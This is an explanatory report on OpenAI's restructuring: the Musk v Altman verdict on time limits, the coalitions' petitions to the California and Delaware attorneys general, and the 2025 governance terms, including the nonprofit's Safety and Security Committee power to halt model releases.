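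The jurors heard little about the dangers of AI. Gonzalez Rogers had agreed in March to let Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had supported Encode's brief, testify about AI companies' incentives, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. But when Molo asked mid-trial what Russell could discuss, the judge said existential risk was outside the trial's scope. She also cut Musk off when he turned to the subject. The jurors did hear former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley explain why they had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

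Her limits followed from the claims. The public-interest test that had let Encode argue about safety applied only to the injunction. At trial, Musk had to prove that his gifts created a trust and that OpenAI's leaders broke its terms. The risk of an AI catastrophe had no bearing on either point.

In closing arguments on 14 May, the two sides disputed whether the donations came with lasting conditions and what the nonprofit had lost (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*), but the jurors did not have to answer either question.

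### Why the jury found the claims too late

California's statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue on his charitable trust claim. Under the discovery rule, that period begins when the person suing knows of the wrong or has good reason to know of it, which can be later than the wrong itself. Musk filed in August 2024, so he had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the wrong before August 2021.

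The pre-trial record contained several events that pointed to an earlier date:

- **2017:** Musk began to suspect that he was "being swindled", as he later testified, and stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million. He went on paying OpenAI's rent.
- **August 2018:** Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP. Musk did not reply.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI announced the new company. Musk asked Altman to say publicly that Musk had no financial interest in it.
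- **July 2019:** Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment.
- **September 2020:** Musk made his last payment. The same month he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned how far it had gone only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. In 2019 Altman had told him that investors should "never expect a profit". Musk also said that OpenAI had hidden how high the profit cap was and how much it had moved out of the nonprofit.

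This was a reasonable argument for getting to trial, and in January Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury should hear it. But Musk's September 2020 comment was a serious problem for him, because someone who believes a company has captured a charity has good reason to start asking questions, even if he does not know the terms of the deal.

The jury unanimously answered only the questions about time limits on its verdict form, which The Decoder reproduced. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". This is consistent with her January ruling, when she had to read the evidence in Musk's favor rather than weigh it, as she could in May. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the same alleged breach.

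### The appeal and the rest of the case

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk called the judge a "terrible activist" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he argued that the outcome created "a precedent to loot charities".

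It did not create a precedent of that kind, because a finding about what one donor knew, and when, does not bind other courts or change the law for other donors. The January ruling was of wider legal interest. It favored donors who want to sue, although other judges can disagree with it.

An appeal would be difficult because, as Gonzalez Rogers said after the verdict, when Musk should have known is a question of fact. Appeals courts normally overturn a trial judge's factual findings only if they are clearly wrong. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicted that the appeal court would consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps about when a reasonable plaintiff should have realized that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won there, he would probably get another trial, since nobody has decided whether a trust existed.

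The verdict also left part of the lawsuit unfinished. *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (Atkins, 2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had put Musk's antitrust claims on hold in April 2025. Those claims were reserved for a later phase, along with others about unfair competition and false advertising and OpenAI's claims against Musk. This can delay an appeal, because a losing party can normally appeal only when the trial court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

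In late May, Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). Accounts of the case from as late as October 2026 mention no Ninth Circuit ruling, so the May dismissal appears to still stand.

### Can private suits enforce a charity's purpose?

The jury's finding does not indicate whether OpenAI kept its promises, because time limits apply to valid claims as well as invalid ones. Legislatures set these limits because memories fade and because people make plans on the assumption that old decisions will stand. OpenAI made the second point about its restructuring, arguing that reversing it after six months would disrupt the plans of the many parties who had relied on it.

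Time limits for suing are a particular problem when a charity changes gradually. In 2019 the nonprofit still controlled the new company, so a donor who sued then would have struggled to show much harm. By the time the harm was easier to show, the deadline could have passed. Musk had the money and lawyers to investigate in 2020, so he is not the best example, but an ordinary donor would find the deadline harder to meet.

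The verdict also has little bearing on the restructuring that safety groups opposed, which closed in October 2025. Musk's case at trial concerned OpenAI's earlier turn to profit, and the jury's finding was about what he should have known years before the restructuring closed. Under California law, a separate later breach can start a new limitations period, so in principle another donor who had given money on clear conditions could still challenge the restructuring. But that donor would have to prove the conditions and then persuade a judge to undo a deal that two attorneys general had accepted.

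The attorneys general have more time. The finding does not bind them because they were not parties to Musk's case, and a California statute gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets. The terms they agreed to in October 2025 restrict them more than any deadline.

A private plaintiff's interests may also differ from the charity's. Musk ran a competitor and had tried to buy OpenAI's assets. According to OpenAI, until three weeks before the trial he was also asking the nonprofit to pay him. An attorney general has no such stake but may have political reasons to settle or hold back.

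Still, Musk's lawsuit produced evidence that the safety groups had no legal way to get. Jennings and Bonta could demand OpenAI's records, but they conducted their reviews in private. The public could read Brockman's notes and the 2022 plan to end the nonprofit's control because Musk had sued.

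## What did the coalitions ask the attorneys general to do?

The attorneys general could act on the charity's founding documents, so the coalitions did not have to show what OpenAI had promised Musk. A group led by the San Francisco Foundation, a large community foundation, asked California to determine the full value of the charity's assets and transfer those assets to charities independent of OpenAI. Not for Private Gain asked both states to keep the nonprofit in control of AGI, whatever price anyone offered for it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but neither coalition was satisfied.

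### The foundations' petition

Bonta's office was already asking OpenAI questions when the first coalition wrote to him. The Markup (2025) reported that the office had asked OpenAI to respond by 8 January 2025 and would not say whether it had done so. Public Citizen, a national advocacy nonprofit, had also sent Bonta several letters.

On 29 January the San Francisco Foundation, the nonprofit LatinoProsperity and 25 other organizations made their own request, asking Bonta to investigate OpenAI and go to court to stop the restructuring (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action*, 2025). They would accept a restructuring only if the charity's assets were independently valued and governed by people with no interest in profit.

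The coalitions' model was the conversions of nonprofit health insurers and hospitals in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. Under pressure from the state, it then funded two new independent foundations with stock and cash worth more than $3 billion. Conversions in California and other states created more than 60 foundations, which started with about $10 billion in total. One of the Blue Cross foundations, the California Endowment, signed the letter to Bonta. So did the California Wellness Foundation, which was created through the conversion of the insurer Health Net.

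In those cases the states made sure that the public was paid when a charity's business became commercial, but they did not stop the change. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reports that Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, took the same view of OpenAI. He said the coalition was not against conversions as such and wanted to make sure "that the assets are properly accounted for".

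The coalition, which by then had about 60 members, including labor unions, filed its formal complaint on 9 April. According to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), the filing would oblige Bonta's office to respond. In the San Francisco Foundation's 29-page *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the petitioners argued that OpenAI had been misusing charitable assets for years. They wrote that its 2019 transfer of staff, research and computing resources to the for-profit company was lawful only because the nonprofit's board kept control. They thought Altman's return within days of his dismissal by the board in 2023 showed that the board no longer had that control.

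The petitioners also objected that OpenAI had removed a commitment to open source technology from its charitable purpose in 2020, soon after its partnership with Microsoft began. They accepted that serious arguments existed against open source AI but suspected that OpenAI's motive was profit. They argued that, under California law, money given before the change still had to serve the old purpose.

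Finally, they argued from federal tax law, under which a charity can lose its exemption if private parties benefit from its earnings. Press reports suggested that Microsoft would receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and then 49 percent until it reached a cap of about $92 billion. The nonprofit would receive 2 percent in that second period.

Some of this evidence was weak. The petitioners had to rely on press reports because OpenAI had not published the terms of its deals. They also wrote that the board learned from Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, but the article they cited was about ChatGPT.

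The petitioners asked Bonta to sue. They wanted an account of everything the nonprofit had received and developed, and a valuation that included its right to control OpenAI. The total had to be at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk's group had bid in February. All the charitable assets would then go to new or existing charities with no ties to OpenAI.

In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, Blackwell gave a much higher figure, "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets". That was roughly the value of the whole business, including the part that investors had claims on.

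It is unclear what the petitioners wanted to happen to control of OpenAI. If the charity's assets included control, moving them would have put a different charity in charge of a leading AI company. But the petitioners also demanded that control be priced, which suggests they expected money instead. A rich independent charity could do a lot of good, but without control it would have no say in whether OpenAI released a dangerous model.

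### The legal argument for keeping control

Not for Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April and published the letter six days later. According to Garrison Lovely's AI newsletter, Obsolete, the letter was written mainly by Page Hedley, Tyler Whitmer and Sunny Gandhi, Encode's political director.

Their argument starts from the purpose stated in OpenAI's articles of incorporation. Building AGI is only a means to that purpose, as Brockman indicated in 2019 when he told an interviewer that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". Courts in Delaware and California interpret a charity's articles much as they interpret a contract. Delaware courts follow the plain meaning unless the text is ambiguous, while California courts also consider outside evidence if the words can reasonably bear the meaning it supports. Not for Private Gain treated the text as clear and cited statements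 like Brockman's in case a court considered outside evidence.

Because the nonprofit's purpose is specific, its directors have to judge any deal by what it does for that purpose. Even if the price for its controlling interest is fair, they must ask whether the nonprofit could do more to help AGI benefit humanity with the money than with the control. The signatories thought no sum could buy the influence the nonprofit already had. They asked the attorneys general to imagine a charity for safe nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

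They also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case about a charitable trust that tried to sell its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods. The state's attorney general sued to stop the sale, and the court found that even an extra payment for control would be inadequate. The case is an example of a court valuing control above its market price, but it does not bind courts in Delaware or California, and the court stressed the unusually close relationship between the trust and the company.

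If giving up control clearly threatens the charity's purpose, it is *ultra vires* (beyond the charity's legal powers) under the *Oberly* ruling, and the attorneys general could block the plan. The signatories added that the attorneys general could influence the business only because they supervised the nonprofit's board, and would lose most of that influence if the board lost control of the business.

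The weakest step in this argument is the comparison between control and money, which is more a practical judgment than a legal one. Lovely was sympathetic to the letter but could imagine a price worth accepting. He suggested that a truly independent charity with $150 billion and a mission to lobby for binding limits on advanced AI might do more for OpenAI's purpose than control of the company, because rivals can overtake a single company that slows down for safety. The signatories accepted that money could in principle buy influence over AGI, but they did not think it could buy as much as control would give in practice.

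They had an easier case against the plan OpenAI had actually proposed. OpenAI had not said its nonprofit would use its new wealth to make AGI safe or beneficial. The shares OpenAI offered would only replace the financial interest the nonprofit already had, so the nonprofit would get nothing for giving up control.

OpenAI's main defense was that it needed capital to compete. The signatories replied that competing serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI building AGI before its rivals, and that the main reason to believe this was the nonprofit's duty to the public. If OpenAI was worried about China, they wrote, it could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American company.

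Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who signed the letter, doubted that OpenAI had a fundraising problem, because a cap of 100 times an investment hardly limits fundraising. His view is hard to reconcile with the conditions investors had attached to their money, although those may have reflected what investors could demand more than what they needed.

### The six safeguards

The signatories listed six protections that the December plan would remove or leave in doubt. Most of them came from Altman's 2023 testimony to the Senate:

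1. Profit comes second to the mission. The PBC's directors would have to weigh investors' interests against it.
2. OpenAI's leaders have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. In a PBC only shareholders could sue, and most of them would want higher returns.
3. Investors' returns have a cap, and the nonprofit receives everything above it. Press reports suggested that the cap would go.
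4. Most directors are independent. OpenAI had not said whether this would be true of the PBC's board. Altman had denied reports that he would receive a 7 percent stake.
5. AGI belongs to the nonprofit, which could offer cheap access to it or even hand it to a government body. Under the plan it would presumably belong to the PBC and its investors. The Financial Times had also reported talks about giving Microsoft access to it.
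6. The Charter's stop-and-assist promise applies. The PBC might repeat it, but could easily abandon it.

OpenAI had not disclosed what would happen to some of the safeguards on the list. The signatories marked the future of the profit cap as "rumored no" and the futures of the independent majority and the stop-and-assist promise as "unknown". Their evidence on the first two safeguards was firmer because it came from Delaware's statute on PBCs.

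The signatories asked the attorneys general to preserve all six protections and to put 13 questions to OpenAI. One question was what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised the protections, and September 2024. Another was who could act if the PBC harmed humanity.

The coalitions also wanted a stronger nonprofit board, since the existing board had agreed to give up its own power. The board would get its own staff and budget, regular information from management, and members who understood the technology. The attorneys general would remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure.

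Both coalitions therefore doubted that the board could stand up to OpenAI's management. The foundations wanted to take the assets away from the board, while the safety groups wanted to reform the board so that it could use its control.

### The change of plan in May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would control the PBC and own a large stake in it, and that the PBC would have the same mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, wrote that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with both attorneys general. His statement does not show how much the coalitions' letters contributed.

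OpenAI also confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. Altman said they had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". If he was right about competition, few investors would ever reach a cap, and the public would lose little from the change. But if OpenAI came to dominate, the nonprofit would receive only its share as an ordinary shareholder, instead of everything above the caps as under the old rules.

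PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reported that Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure. Altman said it worked well enough for investors to keep funding OpenAI. The finance chief of SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, said "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective. Taylor was comparing the plan with the existing structure and SoftBank was comparing it with the December plan, so at least one of them was probably understating the change.

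The foundations kept asking for a separation. Blackwell said OpenAI should move its charitable assets to "an independent public trust completely separate from any for-profit interests", according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*.

On 12 May, Hedley, Whitmer and three others wrote to the attorneys general again. One of the three was Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs. Not for Private Gain called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction". But the signatories thought the plan would still remove the first two safeguards and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI unless OpenAI added special terms. The status of the independent majority and the stop-and-assist promise remained "unknown".

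The coalitions' main objection was that choosing a company's directors does not change the directors' duties. OpenAI's existing operating agreement put the company's duty to its mission before any obligation to make a profit, but the directors of a public benefit corporation are not bound by such a rule.

If the PBC's directors decided they had to release a profitable model that the nonprofit considered too dangerous, the nonprofit could dismiss them. But their replacements would have the same duty to balance interests and might feel bound to make the same decision. A PBC's board decides how much weight each interest gets, so directors who cared about safety could lawfully give it a lot, but nothing would require them to.

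The signatories also thought the restructuring would reduce the nonprofit's day-to-day power. The nonprofit had managed the company through an entity it wholly owned, whereas a controlling shareholder normally elects directors and votes on major transactions. The attorneys general could require the nonprofit to do only what it had the power to do. Shareholders of a PBC can sue over its public benefit, but the signatories knew of no reported case of this in the more than ten years since Delaware's PBC law took effect.

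The coalitions asked that OpenAI write into the PBC's certificate of incorporation that its directors' first duty was to the mission and the Charter, which the coalitions believed Delaware law allowed. They also asked that OpenAI either give the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the operating agreement, including the power to fire directors and executives, or set up an equally strong independent enforcer. They left the profit caps and the ownership of AGI out of these proposals because they considered both important, but less so than an enforceable duty to the mission.

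### OpenAI's letter to California

OpenAI's lawyers answered the foundations' petition in a 13-page letter to Bonta on 15 May. They argued that the change of plan had made most of the petition irrelevant, since the petitioners wanted Bonta to block "a restructuring that is not being contemplated". They also called it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. But OpenAI had proposed that when the petitioners wrote, as Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

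The lawyers added that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason. It would also have to consent to a change of mission or a sale. This met one of the requests that Not for Private Gain had made three days earlier. Whitmer welcomed it but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit had before.

OpenAI argued that even if a charitable trust covered all the nonprofit's assets, those assets were now mainly its financial interest in the for-profit company. The nonprofit had exchanged its earlier assets for that interest in 2019, at a price based on an independent valuation. It still held the interest, so OpenAI argued that nobody had diverted anything. This is a good answer if the valuation was fair, but OpenAI did not give the figure. OpenAI also treated the nonprofit's assets as mainly financial, while the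 coalitions thought control was its most valuable asset.

The petitioners had written that OpenAI should have notified Bonta's office of the 2019 transfer. The lawyers said it had, but the filing they cited dates from November 2020, about 20 months after OpenAI announced the new company.

The lawyers also rejected the comparison with health insurers. They wrote that the nonprofit was not converting and that the California statute behind those cases covers only health facilities. On tax, they compared OpenAI with Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which controls a company that has made deals with Google and Yahoo. This does not fully answer the petitioners' objection, which was about investors' claims on OpenAI's profits, because the lawyers named Mozilla's commercial partners but no outside investors.

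They repeated OpenAI's public argument about capital and added that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier. That supports the decision to seek investors in 2019, but it is weaker evidence about whether those investors needed directors who could put profit ahead of the mission.

The lawyers named Musk nearly twenty times, by Lovely's count. They wrote that Musk and other powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative about OpenAI" for commercial reasons, and that the petitioners' positions echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, a coalition leader, complained to Lovely that OpenAI was implying the coalition worked with Musk. At the same time, OpenAI was emailing the coalition's members about a partnership "built on trust".

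OpenAI's letter contains no evidence that Musk funded or directed either coalition. The foundations had described arguments in his case as persuasive, and they took their minimum valuation from his bid. But they and Musk relied on many of the same founding documents, so similar arguments are weak evidence of cooperation.

Not for Private Gain told Lovely that none of its signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor and that it had received no money from competitors, including Musk. Hinton had welcomed its April letter partly because it did not involve Musk. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported that when OpenAI suggested at the time that some of the former employees worked at Anthropic, the group replied that none of those who signed did.

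The two sides also disagreed about why OpenAI's staff had supported Altman in 2023. The petitioners pointed to the employees' financial stakes, and OpenAI's lawyers said there was "zero support" for the idea that money was the only motive. An anonymous former employee who had signed the staff letter backing Altman told Lovely that employees were then in the middle of selling shares and "had millions of dollars on the line". One person's account cannot establish what hundreds of others were thinking, but the share sale gave them a strong financial reason to want Altman back.

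OpenAI also tried to win over the charitable sector. Six days after the petition, it named the advisers to a new commission on its nonprofit's work. One was Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, whose current head had signed the petition. The commission asked each petitioner for ideas on how the nonprofit could help in areas such as health and education. This addressed the foundations' interest in how the money would be spent, but not their demand that OpenAI give up control of it.

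### What each side left unanswered

OpenAI did not answer the safety groups' main objection. Its lawyers wrote that the PBC would be subject to the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today", and that its directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. They did not explain how a board with that duty could be held to the mission as firmly as before. Nor did they defend removing the profit caps or mention the stop-and-assist promise. They wrote that the nonprofit would "enjoy access" to the technology, which implies that the PBC would own it. But the lawyers were replying to the foundations, and had received the safety groups' objections to the new plan only days earlier, if at all.

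Altman wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. Neither coalition showed that investors would provide this much to a company whose directors had to put the mission first. The safety groups could point out that investors had already put billions into OpenAI under an agreement that included this rule. But many of those investors had done so on the condition that OpenAI change its structure, and outsiders could not tell whether they wanted to change the mission rule too.

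On 4 August 2025 the Not for Private Gain coalition and the foundations' coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, put some of the unresolved questions to OpenAI in an open letter. They organized it with the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. More than 100 people and groups signed, including Hinton and the former OpenAI director Helen Toner, according to Encode AI (2025). The letter's seven questions covered the legal duty to the mission, the nonprofit's powers, directors' financial interests, the profit caps, the sale of AGI, the Charter and the operating agreement.

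The last of these mattered because the operating agreement was not public. The safety groups had asked the attorneys general to preserve at least the powers it gave the nonprofit, but they could not read most of it. An open letter could not force OpenAI to publish the agreement, and the signatories asked only for "at least a basic level of transparency" about OpenAI's legal commitments to the public, as Futurism's *Demand and Deliver* reported.

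On 11 September, Taylor (2025) announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would keep control and hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, above the foundations' minimum of $97.4 billion. But the stake would stay with a nonprofit tied to OpenAI, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that other charities were still questioning the nonprofit's independence in January 2026.

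## What did OpenAI agree to with California and Delaware?

OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would choose the directors of its public benefit corporation (PBC) and that a committee of the nonprofit could stop the release of a model. The PBC's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but may weigh it against profit on everything else. The nonprofit received 26 percent of the PBC but lost the profit caps and its exclusive claim to AGI.

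Bonta's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Jennings issued Delaware's Statement of No Objection the next day. OpenAI also wrote several of the terms into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, which it filed in Delaware on 28 October.

### How the two states' texts differ

The two offices worked together, and most of their conditions match. According to Not for Private Gain (2026), Delaware has no counterpart to California's paragraphs 1 and 6. Delaware's paragraph numbers are therefore one lower than California's for California's paragraphs 2 to 5, and two lower from paragraph 7 onward.

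The extra paragraphs concern California's own interests. Paragraph 1 commits OpenAI to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the PBC in the state, subject to the directors' legal duties. OpenAI must notify Bonta before moving either one. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* says that OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal the company might leave California if it did not get its way. Altman wrote on the day of the deal that he had assured Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

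In paragraph 6, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit holds charitable assets in California. Bonta's authority over a Delaware charity depends partly on that fact.

The two documents also differ in legal form. Lawyers for Bonta's office and for OpenAI signed California's memorandum. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent, and disputes about it go to a state court in San Francisco. Delaware's document is a statement by Jennings that she does not object as long as OpenAI meets her conditions.

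The states also relied on different judgments of whether the price was fair. In paragraph 22, Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Whitmer, the lawyer who helped lead the Not for Private Gain campaign, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded on 4 November 2025, that Jennings had made her position depend on her own financial advisers finding the terms fair.

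### Control of the company

Under California's paragraph 2 (Delaware's paragraph 1), the nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N stock, which only the nonprofit holds. As long as it keeps at least one Class N share, the certificate gives it a majority of the votes in elections for directors. As Bracy pointed out, the nonprofit could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still choose the board. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

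The nonprofit has the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors and can remove them, but the certificate also lets the other shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a critical study, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) count only shares that the nonprofit does not hold toward the two-thirds.

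On that reading, if votes follow ownership, the other investors and employees cannot remove anyone without Microsoft. At closing, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of the PBC, and the other investors and employees owned 47 percent. Two-thirds of their combined 74 percent is about 49 percent, so Microsoft would need support from the holders of nearly half of the others' shares.

Fried and Reiter think the shareholders' power to remove directors matters little, because the nonprofit can immediately replace a removed director with anyone it chooses. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats the power as a weakness, since shareholders could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Both points are reasonable, because the nonprofit would win a long fight over the board's membership, but a director who wants to keep the job may prefer not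 to start one.

Under paragraph 7 (Delaware's 5), the PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create new stock that can vote for directors, with an exception for some shares the PBC issues to buy other companies
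- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock

These vetoes protect the nonprofit's position but do not let it decide what the PBC charges, which customers it serves or what it lobbies for. The nonprofit could decide all of those things when it managed the old company.

The same people also fill most of the seats on both boards. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that this avoids "fragmented governance". When the restructuring closed, only one nonprofit director had no seat on the PBC's board, and paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director. Hedley, who helped organize the letters to the attorneys general, told Obsolete that the overlap significantly undermined the power to hire and fire, because directors would be judging themselves.

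Not for Private Gain also noted that if most of the nonprofit's directors came to put the PBC first, the Class N stock would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. In paragraph 21, the states responded with annual training for directors who sit on both boards, covering the different duties they owe to each.

### The mission-only rule

Paragraph 8 of the California agreement (paragraph 6 of Delaware's) changes what the PBC's directors owe to shareholders. OpenAI put the rule in Article III of the PBC's certificate of incorporation. On safety and security issues, directors "must solely consider the Mission", which is the same as the nonprofit's, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. Article III also protects directors from liability for following the rule, so investors who lose money when directors put safety first have no claim against them.

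In May 2025, Not for Private Gain objected that a PBC's directors would be allowed, but not required, to consider safety. The new rule addresses this objection, but the duty it creates covers only safety and security decisions. The signatories had asked for it to cover all decisions.

On other matters, the ordinary and very loose PBC standard applies. Fried and Reiter point out that a board could weigh shareholders, the people the company affects and the mission equally, or give profit only 20 percent of the weight. Courts accept a decision by informed directors with no personal interest in it unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Even if directors without a conflict of interest fail that test, the certificate generally spares them from paying damages.

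Fried and Reiter wrote mainly about the danger to investors, so they stressed that directors are free to put profit last. Directors are also free to put it first, so the standard does little to hold either kind of board accountable.

The scope of the rule depends on which decisions count as "safety and security", and nobody has published a full definition. Both states' texts include everything the Safety and Security Committee does. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the committee could arguably decide for itself what falls within its remit. Not for Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover areas such as lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

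### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee existed before the restructuring, and the states prevented OpenAI from moving it to the PBC. Under paragraph 9 (paragraph 7 in Delaware's), it remains a committee of the nonprofit's board, with the powers the board gave it in a resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The PBC and the nonprofit also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and send Bonta a copy.

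Paragraph 10 bars the chair, Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor Zico Kolter, from sitting on the PBC's board. He can attend all meetings of that board and its committees without a vote, and he must be given the same safety information as its directors. In November 2025 the safety committee's other members were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, all of whom also sat on the PBC's board.

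Under paragraph 11 (paragraph 9 in Delaware's version), the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI sets those thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for judging whether a model is safe enough to release. The company can rewrite that policy, but loosening it would not reduce the committee's power.

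### If the chair and the company disagree

Suppose OpenAI's staff test a new model and conclude it is within the thresholds, but Kolter believes the tests missed a serious way of misusing it. He would probably hear about the model before its release through his access to the PBC's board. If he needed to look further, the nonprofit could ask the PBC for staff and for access to the model. Because Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, he owes his duty to the nonprofit and its mission, not to the PBC's investors.

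Kolter could not stop the release alone, because the power belongs to the committee. OpenAI has not disclosed how the committee votes, but if it needs a majority of its four members, he would have to persuade two of the other three. As nonprofit directors, they would owe their duty to the mission. As PBC directors, they would also have to set aside the lost revenue, because the mission-only rule covers the committee's decisions.

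The committee could vote to halt the model without showing that the model had crossed a threshold. The PBC would then have to hold it back or add the safeguards the committee wanted. The PBC's directors could object, but only by arguing from the mission. They might argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, or even that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for research that benefits humanity, which is close to a commercial argument. The committee could reject these arguments.

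Investors could do little about it. The certificate protects directors who follow the mission-only rule. Shareholders might remove some of the committee's members from the PBC's board, but they would stay on the nonprofit's board and the committee.

If Kolter lost the vote, the release would go ahead. He could appeal to the nonprofit's full board, which can replace the PBC's directors, but most of its members are also PBC directors. The agreements do not specifically require anyone to tell the attorneys general that he was outvoted. If Bonta or Jennings found out, they could argue that the committee breached its duty by allowing the release for commercial reasons. A member who honestly thought the model was safe would have a good defense.

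Under the December 2024 plan, the PBC's board would have weighed Kolter's concern against the revenue, and the nonprofit would have had no formal say. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board could have told the company not to release the model. The 2025 terms most resemble the 2019 structure in cases like this one.

### Access, the Charter and independent directors

California's paragraph 13 (Delaware's 11) requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research, intellectual property and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, and the PBC cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. On paper this is one of the strongest terms, because the part-time directors who oversee the company need information and help, and the company cannot block oversight by refusing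 to cooperate. But the nonprofit has to request this support, and it is less likely to do so because its board overlaps with the PBC's.

Paragraph 4 (paragraph 3 in Delaware's) requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. This keeps the stop-and-assist promise, which OpenAI had not mentioned in its December plan. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI did not write the Charter into the PBC's certificate, and according to Not for Private Gain, the promise could not legally bind the company without that step. The clause may be more useful as evidence of what the mission means, because it makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that its mission is to build AGI first.

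Paragraph 15 (Delaware's 13) requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides whether a director meets this test. Under paragraph 16, only independent directors can sit on the committees that handle audits, pay and nominations.

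OpenAI had concluded that all the directors it named on the day of the deal were independent except Altman, an employee. Obsolete applied a stricter reading of independence, under which three more directors arguably did not qualify. The businesses of Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and D'Angelo were customers of OpenAI or stood to gain from its commercial activity. Without these four, the PBC's eight-person board would have no independent majority.

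### What the attorneys general receive

Before the restructuring, the attorneys general could investigate OpenAI, but OpenAI was not obliged to stay in regular contact with them. Under the agreements, members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet each office twice a year, and senior PBC staff four times a year. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not normally require of a PBC.

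Under paragraph 19 of California's text (paragraph 17 of Delaware's), the nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a significant cut in its Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts to examine such a proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The notice gives the attorneys general time to go to court, but not a veto. They must also get advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, though California's text doesn't specify how many days.

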